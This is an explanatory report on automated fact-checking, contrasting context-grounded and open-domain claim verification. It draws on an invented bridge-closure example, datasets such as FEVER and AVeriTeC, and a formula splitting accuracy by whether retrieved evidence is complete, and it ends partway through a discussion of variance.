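# Context-grounded and open-domain claim verification: what removing retrieval shows about a model's reasoning

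## How a claim is checked against evidence

Claim verification means deciding whether evidence supports or contradicts a statement. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact do this by hand, and a single claim can take a professional several hours or days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists have tried to automate the work by splitting it into steps. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now carry out every step.

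In this field, a claim is a statement that someone can check against evidence. Guo and colleagues give "I woke up at 7 am today" as an example that does not qualify, because nobody could collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" as another, because it is an opinion. Open-domain verification covers the full procedure for checking a claim, including the search for evidence, while context-grounded verification supplies the evidence with the claim and leaves only the judging.

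### From claim to verdict

An invented example is the claim "The Velmar Bridge was closed for longer in 2024 than in 2023." A large collection of documents contains two passages that are useful for checking it, though neither compares the two years. According to one, the bridge closed on 14 March 2023 and reopened on 2 May. According to the other, it was closed for 61 days in 2024.

A typical system starts with a retriever, which searches the collection and returns the documents that look most relevant to the claim. A selection step then keeps a handful of sentences or passages from those documents. These form the evidence packet, the only retrieved text that the last component, the verifier, receives. The verifier reads the claim and the packet and gives a verdict. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built an early system of this kind, which fetched five documents per claim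 and then kept five sentences.

Search includes every step up to producing the packet. In the bridge example, it involves finding both passages among thousands of others and discarding irrelevant ones, such as an article about the bridge's architect. The remaining steps are inference. The verifier has to identify that both passages concern the same bridge, count the days from 14 March to 2 May (49), determine that 61 is more than 49, and conclude that the claim holds. The count also requires the lengths of March and April, which neither passage gives.

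The division is imperfect because finding evidence can require some inference. The claim is about duration, but the 2023 passage contains only two dates, so a retriever that selects it has already made a small connection between the dates and the duration. Refuting evidence can be even less obviously related to the claim. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island is enough to refute this claim, although the claim does not mention Hawaii.

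Newer systems follow a less fixed order of steps. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a language model first splits a complex claim into sub-claims, then gathers evidence and writes a justification with its verdict. For the bridge, each sub-claim would give the closure length for one year. The order is even less fixed in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026), where the model chooses its own tools, including web search, scholarly search and running code, over up to eight rounds. Search and inference then alternate, because what the model concludes from one passage affects its next query.

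Most research uses three verdicts: supported, refuted, and not enough information (NEI). Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, credit FEVER with making this the standard formulation. With both passages in the packet, the bridge claim is supported. If the second passage gave the length of the 2024 closure as 40 days, the claim would be refuted. If the packet contains only the 2024 passage, the right answer is NEI, because 61 days cannot be compared with an unknown number. The correct verdict for a packet can therefore differ from the correct verdict for the whole collection. A verifier that receives half the evidence is right to answer NEI, but a benchmark whose answer key lists "supported" will mark it wrong.

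Researchers mostly avoid calling claims "true" or "false". Guo and colleagues note that verification systems often do not assess the evidence itself, so a verdict can only describe how the claim relates to the evidence. If the newspaper printed the wrong reopening date, a verifier could work correctly and still label a false claim as supported.

### Entailment, and how strict it is

The verifier looks for a relation called textual entailment. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined it for a 2005 competition run by the research network PASCAL, in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). A text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would typically infer the hypothesis from it. The 2008 edition of the competition split the negative answers into contradiction and "unknown", which correspond to refuted and NEI. The task is also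 called natural language inference. In its classic form, the system is given the text, whereas fact-checking systems usually have to find it.

Textual entailment is a looser relation than logical consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, a conclusion follows in the strict sense only if the premises could not be true while the conclusion was untrue. Premises that make a conclusion very likely give at best an inductively valid argument. Textual entailment includes both kinds of inference. Under the 2005 guidelines, annotators were to count inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)". The organisers illustrated the rule with a text about a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, paired with the claim that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair as entailed, although he could in theory have been wounded in the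 shootout and died in 1994.

The bridge claim has the same kind of gap, because the two passages don't rule out a second closure in autumn 2023. Twenty more days of closure would bring that year's total to 69 and make the claim false. Most readers would assume that the passage covers all of the 2023 closure and would answer "supported". A reader who answered NEI would be too strict, but would not have made a logical mistake.

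Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish several relations that are often called "entailment." "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form alone, whatever the adjectives mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean. "Some students managed to pass the exam" suggests that some students failed but doesn't entail it in either way. In practice, annotators decide which inferences count. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this "entailment by democracy" and object that it sets no standard for correct inference, so a model could score well by copying common human fallacies. The objection matters when a verification score is used to measure reasoning, especially in cases like the possible second closure, where the label depends on how much benefit of the doubt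 the annotators gave.

Datasets also differ in how much background knowledge annotators may use. Entailment guidelines quoted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) allow annotators to presuppose common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO. FEVER's rules were stricter. Annotators who read that Shakira is a Colombian singer still had to label "Shakira is Canadian" as NEI, because people can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to rely on their own knowledge of the world.

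### Search methods and scores

Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the claim, and its standard formula is BM25. Embedding search uses a model to turn the claim and each passage into a list of numbers, then ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the claim's, so "shut to traffic" can match "closed". Which works better depends heavily on the material. On the LIMIT test set, in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), BM25 found 93.6% of the relevant documents in its first 100 results, while the embedding model E5-Mistral 7B, using 4,096 numbers per text, found 8.3%. In tests on scientific abstracts by Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, the two methods performed almost equally well, and combining them worked slightly better on average than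 using either alone.

Recall at k, the usual measure of a retriever, is the share of the wanted material that appears among its first k results. For claim verification, the wanted material is the gold evidence, the passages that human annotators marked as settling the claim. The blended search of Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues placed a gold sentence first for 56% of claims, in the top three for 84% and in the top five for 94%. Those figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because the search ran inside a single abstract that the researchers already knew to be the right one. Thorne and colleagues searched Wikipedia with a keyword method and found all the documents they needed for 25% of claims after one result, 55% after five and 87% after a hundred.

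The two studies also define retrieval success differently. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues require at least one gold sentence to be retrieved, while Thorne and colleagues require every necessary document. A retriever that returned the 2024 passage about the Velmar Bridge but missed the 2023 one would succeed under the first definition, but the verifier still could not settle the claim.

For verdicts, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share that are correct. It misleads when one label dominates. In the benchmark of 2,035 claims that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues assembled, 50.4% carry the label "not enough evidence", so a program that always gives that answer, without reading anything, is 50.4% accurate. Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each label one computes precision (how many of the system's uses of the label were right) and recall (how many of the claims that deserved the label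 got it), and combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels. The program that always answers "not enough evidence" scores 0.67 on that label and zero on the other two, so its macro-F1 is 0.22.

Some benchmarks require systems to return evidence as well as a verdict. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) describes two measures used in FEVER. Label accuracy ignores the evidence, while the stricter "FEVER score" counts a supported or refuted verdict only if the system also returned one complete set of gold sentences. The FEVER score therefore depends on both the retriever and the verifier.

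### Two datasets: FEVER and AVeriTeC

FEVER, released in 2018, contains 185,445 claims, all written for the dataset. Thorne and colleagues took sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and asked annotators to write short factual claims from them. The annotators then altered the claims in six ways: paraphrasing, negating, swapping in a similar or a dissimilar entity or relation, and making the claim more general or more specific. Only some of these alterations changed whether the claim was true.

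Labelling was a separate task in which an annotator saw the claim, the opening section of the page it was about, and the opening sections of the pages linked from that page, but was not told which sentence the claim came from. The annotator chose one of the three labels and, for supported and refuted claims, recorded the sentences that justified the choice as gold evidence. About 17% of claims needed more than one sentence, and about 12% needed sentences from more than one page, as the bridge claim would if each year's closure had its own article.

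The NEI ("not enough info") label was meant for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle. The guidelines also advised spending no more than two or three minutes on a claim, so in practice the label sometimes means that a person looked briefly and found nothing. NEI claims have no gold evidence, so anyone who wants to give a verifier evidence for one has to choose a substitute. Thorne and colleagues tried both a random Wikipedia sentence and a sentence from the page closest to the claim. A random sentence is usually off the subject, which makes NEI easy to spot.

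The labels seem fairly good. The makers rechecked 227 examples and found 91.2% correct. Only four had the wrong label, and insufficient evidence was a more common fault. The gold evidence is incomplete. For a 1% sample of the claims, expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia with no suggested time limit, and the ordinary annotators had recorded 72% of the evidence the experts found. A system can therefore retrieve good evidence and get no credit for it.

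Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built AVeriTeC in response to the artificiality of datasets like FEVER. It contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. One annotator extracted each claim from the published article and added missing context, such as which country "we have 21 million unemployed" refers to. A second annotator recorded the evidence as questions and answers, with a web source for each answer. Annotators could not use the fact-checking article itself as a source, and the search tool showed only pages dated before the claim. Even so, around 6% of answers in the development set came from a fact-checking site, mostly because another organisation had covered the same claim earlier.

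A third annotator, who had not seen the article, then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If that verdict matched the second annotator's, the claim went into the dataset. If not, new people repeated the evidence and checking stages, and the claim was dropped after a second mismatch. This directly tests whether the recorded evidence is enough for a reader to reach the verdict, and FEVER did not apply an equivalent test to every claim. AVeriTeC also has a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", for claims that sources disagree on or that mislead by leaving out context. Because journalists tend to pick dubious claims to check, 62% of the test claims are refuted and only 6% are NEI.

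AVeriTeC allows looser inference than FEVER. Annotators may use common sense in their written justifications. For example, if the claim is that 50% of a group was vaccinated by 1 February and the evidence shows 33% on 31 January, an annotator may reason that such a jump in one day is unlikely.

Scoring evidence from the open web is harder than scoring Wikipedia sentences because many pages can establish the same fact. Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured word-level similarity between a system's questions and answers and the gold ones, and gave credit for a verdict only when the similarity was at least 0.25. When two sets of human annotators worked on the same 100 claims, their evidence had an average similarity of 0.22, below the threshold, often because they had used different sources to reach the same verdict. For the 2025 competition on the dataset, the organisers switched to using a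 language model to compare evidence, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes.

The question-and-answer format can shift some of the reasoning from the verifier to the annotator. About half of AVeriTeC's answers are copied from the source, but roughly a quarter are in the annotator's own words. For the Velmar Bridge, an annotator might ask how long the 2023 closure lasted and copy out the two dates, or might write "49 days". In the second case the annotator has done the subtraction, and the verifier only has to compare two numbers.

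## The two settings and the cases between them

### What each verdict means

In context-grounded verification, a system receives a claim c and an evidence packet E, and judges whether E supports c, refutes c, or does neither, regardless of any evidence outside E. In open-domain verification, the system receives only c and access to a collection K, such as Wikipedia or the web. It has to build its own evidence packet from K before it can judge c, and people usually read its verdict as a judgment of whether c is true.

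The judging step looks the same in both settings. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes it as predicting a verdict from a claim and some evidence, and uses one symbol for evidence that somebody selected in advance and another for evidence that the system retrieved. *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) calls the settings "gold evidence" and "open book". They differ in whether the system is responsible for finding the evidence. If a claim depends on the 2023 closure of the Velmar Bridge and the evidence doesn't mention it, a context-grounded system should report that the evidence is insufficient, whereas an open-domain system should have kept looking.

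*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise test for support. A statement s is attributable to source passages P if a generic hearer would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the sentence "According to P, s", where s is interpreted as of a time t. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to that paragraph, although the paragraph doesn't include his age. The test extends easily to the other two verdicts. P refutes s if the hearer would affirm "According to P, not s", and the verdict is NEI if the hearer would affirm neither sentence.

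Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether s is true, and leave the quality of the source to a separate measure. Reading an open-domain verdict as a verdict on truth means assuming that the search found what K contains on the subject and that K is accurate and complete enough to settle it. Even a system that can search the whole web judges a claim by the evidence available to it. *OpenFC* (2026) describes a fact-checking agent that searches the web. Under its prompt, the agent decides whether the "available evidence" supports the claim, refutes it, fails to resolve it or materially conflicts, and it can't use information from after a cutoff date.

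Researchers who study language model errors draw a similar distinction. In *ContextCheck*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness as consistency with a specified source and factuality as consistency with world knowledge. They add that checking factuality requires open-domain retrieval, while checking faithfulness requires only the supplied document. Context-grounded verification therefore measures faithfulness, and open-domain verification aims at factuality.

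Researchers do not use these terms consistently, however. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), some treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two terms mean the same thing. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) reserves "faithfulness" for whether a citation reflects the process that actually led the model to its answer. "Closed-world" is also ambiguous. Yin and colleagues use it to mean only that someone supplies the source, while in *When Verification Fails* (2026) it means that a verifier rejects any claim the evidence does not fully support.

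### Four hard cases

Suppose that a film crew closed the Velmar Bridge for one afternoon in August 2024, and that the packet is a council report whose detailed list of that year's closures omits this one. The claim "A film crew closed the Velmar Bridge in 2024" is true, but the context-grounded verdict is NEI, even if the model learned about the filming in training. The open-domain verdict is supported, provided that the search finds a source that mentions the filming.

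Some annotators would mark this claim as refuted by the report, because they would expect a list of closures to be complete. Dataset makers also disagree about how to label such omissions. FEVER's annotators had to label "Shakira is Canadian" as NEI when the evidence described her only as Colombian. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, found NEI unnatural here and chose refuted for the same claim and sentence. They instead asked annotators, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues allow "refuted" when evidence would almost certainly exist if the claim were true, but doesn't, as when a government body is said to have shut down the internet and its regular announcements don't mention it. Annotators who are still in doubt should choose "not enough evidence". *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help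 Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) goes further and counts a claim as refuted when a thorough search finds nothing in its favour.

Counting a source's silence as refutation can change results a great deal. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and compared the claims in them with Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it refuted 1.2% of the claims and had too little information to judge 30.5%. If silence counted as refutation, the share of claims labeled false would rise to almost 32%. One remedy is to state the convention in the prompt. *ClosureBench* (2026) keeps the facts of each case the same and states which assumption about their completeness applies. The prompt then determines whether "unknown" is the right answer, so annotators don't have to guess.

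The second case is a false claim that the context supports, as with the misprinted reopening date. If the newspaper gave 2 June instead of 2 May, the 2023 closure appears to have lasted 80 days instead of 49. A packet with this article and the 61-day figure for 2024 supports the claim that the bridge was closed for longer in 2023 than in 2024. The correct context-grounded verdict is "supported", although the claim is false. The open-domain verdict is "refuted" if the search finds the council's notice of the reopening and the system gives it more weight than the newspaper.

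Annotators are unlikely to disagree about the context-grounded verdict here unless they know the real date and let it influence them. Thorne and colleagues dealt with the same issue in their guidelines for the annotators who wrote FEVER's claims. They warned that some of the Wikipedia text might be inaccurate and told the annotators that checking it was not their job. Annotators are more likely to disagree about the open-domain verdict, because they have two sources that contradict each other. One person would trust the council and answer "refuted", while another would prefer a label for conflicting evidence, which AVeriTeC and OpenFC provide.

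Sources can also seem to conflict when neither is wrong. *SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) collected research abstracts that support or refute scientific claims. Of the 81 claims with at least two such abstracts, 16 had evidence on both sides, often because an abstract dealt with a narrower question than the claim did. For example, most of the evidence refuted the claim that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer, but one abstract indicated a lower risk of thyroid cancer.

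Time causes a different problem. An article dated 20 March 2023 correctly reports that the Velmar Bridge is closed. The claim to check today is "The Velmar Bridge is closed." The open-domain verdict is "refuted", because a search can find the reopening on 2 May 2023 and the bridge's present status. The context-grounded verdict depends on the time t in the definition by Rashkin and colleagues. The claim is "supported" if read as of March 2023 but "NEI" if read as of today, because an old report of a closure doesn't establish whether the bridge has reopened. Annotators who aren't given a date for the claim will probably split between these two answers, and many will choose "supported" simply because the wording matches.

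*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests this problem with internet standards documents, which regularly replace one another. Its questions ask which document specified a given subject on a given date, so the same answer is right before a replacement and wrong after it. Four language models judged the answers using both documents' titles, dates and abstracts. When they also had a correct record of which document had replaced which, they caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half of the record's links, so that it listed some replaced documents as still in force. On the 24 outdated citations affected, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the texts alone and only one with the faulty record added. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. A packet can therefore lead a verifier to the wrong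 verdict even when it contains enough to show that a source is out of date.

Stating when evidence stops applying can help models use it correctly. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports an experiment on 50 cases in which newer guidance had reversed older guidance. The models saw the same evidence twice, once with an evaluation date before the reversal and once with a date after it. Changing the date alone had little effect on their answers. Once the prompt also stated when the evidence stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched its answer correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

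Dataset labels also go out of date. *CAAFC* (2026) gave three language models newly retrieved evidence and examined the claims on which all three contradicted a dataset's label. It traced every such contradiction to outdated information or missing context in the dataset's evidence. An open-domain system that finds newer sources than the annotators had can therefore be marked wrong for a correct verdict.

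The last case is a claim that follows from the context only when combined with everyday knowledge. The 49-day count for 2023 already relies on the lengths of March and April, and almost everyone would call a claim based on it supported. "The Velmar Bridge was closed on Easter Sunday 2023" is harder to judge. It is true because Easter fell on 9 April that year, but far fewer people know that date than know the length of April. In the open-domain setting the verdict is supported, since the system can look up the date of Easter. In the context-grounded setting it is supported if the rules allow common knowledge of this kind and NEI if they don't.

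Rashkin and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which a text gives the running times of three films and the claim is that the full running time of "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy is 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, which the researchers describe as knowledge that may vary from person to person. They told their annotators to apply the "according to" test strictly. FEVER's instructions were to use common sense but not world knowledge, and it is not obvious which of the two the date of Easter is. A prompt in *FaithLens* (2025) is more lenient and accepts any statement that the document "strongly implied".

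Annotators' disagreements are often about whether the evidence is enough to support or refute a claim. *VERISCORE* (2024) lists indirect evidence, which needs an intermediate step of reasoning, among four sources of disagreement in a small study with human annotators. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues had several people label each section of a Wikipedia article against a claim. The annotators agreed fully on 63,201 sections. They split between supported and neutral on 20,366, between refuted and neutral on 10,778, and between supported and refuted on only 6,248.

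### Why "not enough information" depends on the collection

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) emphasises that NEI describes a claim together with a body of evidence, not the claim alone. For example, "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" is correctly labelled NEI when the evidence is ten passages about Fiji's climate and rugby teams. If the evidence is all of Wikipedia, the correct label is refuted, because Wikipedia also contains the sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island.

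The supported and refuted verdicts also depend on the evidence collection. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues point out that "the legal drinking age is 18" gets one label with evidence about Britain and another with evidence about the United States. In their dataset, 15% of claims had both supporting and refuting sections. Adding passages to a collection can thus change NEI to supported or refuted, or turn a clear verdict into a conflict.

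NEI differs from the other verdicts in how hard it is to confirm. A person can check an NEI verdict against ten passages by reading all ten, but nobody can read all of a large collection to confirm that nothing in it settles the claim. FEVER's NEI labels, for example, can rest on a search of two or three minutes. Wadden and colleagues had experts check only the claim-abstract pairs that existing systems had ranked as most likely to contain evidence, and assumed that every other pair was NEI. When they enlarged the collection from about 5,000 abstracts to 500,000, this procedure added 251 pairs with evidence to the 209 already known. An open-domain NEI can therefore mean either that the collection contains no answer or that the search did not find one. The verdict can also become outdated, because later sources may settle claims that were unverifiable at the time, as Saeed and Razniewski note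 about their experiments from early 2026.

Context-grounded NEI is also ambiguous. According to Qiu and colleagues, benchmarks give the label to an empty evidence field, an off-topic passage, and a relevant passage that omits the decisive fact. Only the last requires the verifier to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. The researchers trained a small language model with a fixed "no evidence" marker as the only kind of NEI example. The model recognised the marker perfectly, but it did not answer NEI on any of 54 examples whose evidence people had confirmed was related but insufficient.

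### Settings between a fixed packet and the live web

Many experiments use something between hand-picked passages and an unrestricted search. IndicClaimVer (2026), a shared task for English, Hindi, Bengali and code-mixed text, offers both a "Closed Evidence Setting" and an "Open Evidence Setting". The table lists both among the main alternatives.

| Setting | What is fixed | What varies | Example |
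|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passages only | A packet that annotators judged sufficient | How the verifier reads the packet | "Gold evidence" tests by Zheng and Lee |
| Gold passages among distractors | A pool that contains the gold passages | Which passages the system relies on | Closed Evidence subtask of IndicClaimVer |
| A whole supplied document | The document, whether or not it settles the claim | Which parts the verifier uses | Yin and colleagues |
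| A frozen set of search results | The results of an earlier search, including its failures | What the system selects from them | MultiFC, a dataset of claims from fact-checking sites |
| A fixed corpus | The collection, often a dated snapshot | The queries, the retriever and the packet | FEVER, with Wikipedia as of June 2017 |
| The live web | The claim, and sometimes a cutoff date | The pages themselves, the search engine and the packet | *OpenFC* |

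The first three rows are context-grounded, and the last two are open-domain. Frozen search results have features of both. Every verifier receives the same material, so researchers can compare verifiers fairly, but the material may not settle the claim, and a low score may still reflect a poor search. Researchers must also still decide which of the frozen results a system may use. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) prepared two versions of a stored evidence pool, one complete and one limited to items with a recovered date no later than the claim's. Only 45% of the true-or-false claims in the training set kept any evidence in the limited version.

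The size of a fixed corpus also affects whether a task counts as open-domain. *Fact or Fiction* (2020) introduced the SciFact dataset, which has a corpus of 5,183 abstracts. The researchers added distractors from papers that the same article cites in a different paragraph, to make the task more like searching a large research library. A system still has to search this corpus, but Wadden and colleagues reserve "open-domain" for corpora of hundreds of thousands of documents.

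*IndicClaimBuster* (Pal, Jana and Das, 2025) presents a dataset of about 9,000 claims with three pieces of evidence each, and IndicClaimVer has a similar design. For the shared task, annotators compared three pieces of evidence for each claim, one collected by a person and two written by language models. They chose the best piece and used it to label the claim as supported or refuted. In the Closed Evidence subtask, a system receives a claim and a pool of candidate evidence, and must select the most relevant piece before giving its verdict. The distractors may include the two pieces that the annotators did not choose, so a system can select the "wrong" evidence and still have good grounds for the right verdict.

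In the Open Evidence subtask, a system receives only the claim. It has to search open sources such as Wikipedia or the web, then return a summary of its evidence, a verdict and a justification. The answer key is still based on the piece of evidence the annotators preferred, which the system may never find. Neither subtask includes an NEI label, so a system that finds nothing useful has to guess between supported and refuted.

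## The argument for supplying the evidence

Researchers often supply the evidence so that they can compare how well models reason. When two systems search for themselves and one scores higher, it may have reasoned better or it may have found better passages. Giving both systems the same passages seems to rule out the second explanation.

Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, make this argument for HERB, a benchmark that imitates search inside a software company. They used language models to generate 39,190 items, mostly chat messages, but also documents, meeting transcripts and records of code changes. The benchmark has 815 questions that can be answered from this material, such as which customer has the most unresolved bugs. In the main test, a model has to search the whole collection. In the "oracle" test, it receives only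 the items linked to the question, which make up about 0.2% of the text. According to the paper, this setup "removes the variability introduced by retrieval" and allows "a controlled comparison of each model's reasoning capabilities". HERB tests question answering, but the same argument applies to verdicts on claims.

The models' ranking changed a great deal between the two tests. GPT-4o came first of eight models when they did their own searching, with an average score of 33 out of 100, but last in the oracle test, with 62. Gemini-2.5-Flash came fourth in the search test, with 25, and first in the oracle test, with 86. These results suggest that GPT-4o was good at searching and comparatively bad at reasoning, but that conclusion depends on several assumptions that the scores alone don't establish.

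### Five premises and a conclusion

For claim verification, the full argument is:

1. End-to-end accuracy depends on the evidence packet as well as on the verifier.
2. Giving every verifier the same packet removes differences between packets.
3. The packet is sufficient for the claim's label.
4. The verdict comes from the packet and not from memory.
5. Reaching the label from the packet takes inference.

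Therefore, differences between the verifiers' scores reflect differences in their reasoning.

Few people would dispute that accuracy depends on the packet. According to *RARE* (2026), end-to-end accuracy depends on retrieval quality, the model's ability to use what it receives, and its parametric knowledge (what it remembers from training). *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tests the premise directly by changing only the evidence that a single verifier receives. Premise 2 is true almost by definition.

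Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient for a question if it makes some answer plausible, whether or not that answer is correct. Anyone can therefore judge sufficiency without the answer key. By this definition, the packet with the misprinted reopening date for the Velmar Bridge is sufficient, although it settles the claim wrongly. The argument needs a stronger premise, that the packet settles the claim as the label indicates or, for claims labelled NEI, leaves it open. Somebody also has to assemble such a packet, and the verifier is never tested on that work.

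The last two premises concern how the verifier reaches its verdict. A model that remembers a fact from training can give the right label without reading the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that verifiers often keep their verdicts after the supporting evidence is removed. If the packet repeats the claim in nearly the same words, a verifier can also succeed by matching the wording. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) finds that direct extraction of this kind dominates the nine datasets it analyses.

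Scores can rise or fall when these premises fail. Missing passages usually lower them, while memory and word matching raise them, so a benchmark with all of these faults could still produce an average that looks normal.

### Accuracy with and without the evidence

Suppose that every packet is either complete, meaning that it contains everything needed to settle the claim, or incomplete. Let r be the probability that the packet is complete, a the verifier's accuracy when it is, and b the verifier's accuracy when it isn't. A correct verdict can come about with a complete packet, which has probability r·a, or with an incomplete one, which has probability (1 − r)·b. These cases never overlap, so their probabilities add up:

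accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·b

The right-hand side also equals b + r(a − b), so accuracy rises linearly as search improves, from b when search always fails to a when it always succeeds. Supplying sufficient evidence sets r to 1, which makes accuracy equal to a. Real systems can't guarantee sufficient evidence, which is why *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) describes its gold-evidence setting as "not deployable" but "methodologically useful".

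The table applies the formula to two invented verifiers. A is better with the evidence, and B is much better without it.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with complete evidence (a) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy without it (b) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| End-to-end accuracy at r = 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| End-to-end accuracy at r = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| End-to-end accuracy at r = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

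A's accuracy is 0.30 + 0.60r and B's is 0.60 + 0.20r. They are equal when 0.40r = 0.30, so B is more accurate when r is below 0.75 and A is more accurate when r is above it. If a team tested both with a weak retriever, B would give more correct verdicts, but the team would be wrong to conclude that B makes better use of evidence.

Published versions of this formula differ in how they treat failed searches. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) multiplies the probability of correct retrieval by the probability of a correct answer given correct retrieval, which is r·a without the second term. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) keeps the second term and splits it by whether the model abstained, answered correctly or answered incorrectly.

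In their experiments, changing the retriever reversed the ranking of two models. They tested three models with three retrievers on 10,000 FEVER claims. Keyword search found the annotated evidence for 46% of claims, and with this retriever Apertus 8B judged 76% of claims correctly and Qwen3.5 9B judged 71% correctly. Embedding search found the evidence for 60%, and both models scored 75%. A hybrid of the two methods found it for 66%, and Qwen3.5 scored 84% to Apertus's 80%.

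The ranking flipped as in the invented example, but r was not the only thing that changed. The researchers' estimates for keyword search imply that a and b were 0.87 and 0.66 for Apertus, and 0.93 and 0.52 for Qwen3.5. If those numbers had stayed the same, the ranking would have flipped only at r = 0.71, and Apertus would still have been narrowly ahead with hybrid search. Qwen3.5 moved ahead because its b rose from 0.52 to 0.66. It abstained 43% of the time when keyword search missed the annotated evidence, but only 27% of the time when hybrid search missed it, and its accuracy when it did answer was about the same.

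This may be because hybrid search's failures were less serious. The researchers counted a search as successful only if it returned the annotated evidence, so some failed searches may have returned other paragraphs containing the same fact. Whatever the reason, b depends on the retriever as well as the verifier. The formula is exact for each pairing, but values measured with one retriever may not hold for another.

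### What accuracy without the evidence contains

In question-answering tests, Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient, and they examined why. Some answers came from memory. Others could have been lucky guesses, since a random answer to a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right. In some cases, the context contained part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. For example, one context listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to remember which role one of them had played on television.

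Guessing can be very effective in claim verification. On AVeriTeC's test claims, a program that always answers "refuted" has a b of 0.62, slightly higher than verifier B's.

Correct abstention is harder to classify because the right verdict for an incomplete packet may not match the answer key, as with the Velmar Bridge claim. A verifier might always answer NEI when the packet is incomplete. On claims that the collection settles, its b would then be 0 if the key is based on the collection and 1 if it is based on the packet.

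Von Däniken and colleagues therefore report two kinds of success. "Task success" means giving the correct answer. "Generator success" means answering correctly when the evidence is complete and abstaining when it isn't. With keyword search on FEVER, Apertus scored higher than Qwen3.5 on task success (76% vs. 71%) but lower on generator success (50% vs. 66%). Apertus got more claims right partly because it more often answered without the annotated evidence.

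Supplying complete evidence hides all of this by giving b a weight of zero. Hiding guesses and the use of memory in place of missing evidence is largely the purpose. But it also hides whether the verifier detects that evidence is missing, which is surely part of reasoning about evidence. A verifier that abstains when a passage is missing can have the same a as one that guesses "refuted", though most people would trust the first more. A benchmark can test this ability by including some packets that leave the claim open.

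A verifier can receive a complete evidence packet, ignore it and still give the right verdict from memory. That verdict counts toward *a* just as one based on the evidence does, so the argument needs premise 4 even when *r* is 1.

Giving the verifier the claim with no evidence may not be a good way to estimate b, because an incomplete packet can affect a model differently from an empty one. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no retrieved text and on only 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Part of the drop is reasonable, because some of the retrieved text contained the answer. However, models given insufficient context often answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

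### Which variation a fixed packet removes

The case for a shared packet can also be made in terms of variance. Take one claim and one verifier, and let Y be 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let E be the packet, which can vary with the retriever. The law of total variance divides the variation in Y into two parts:

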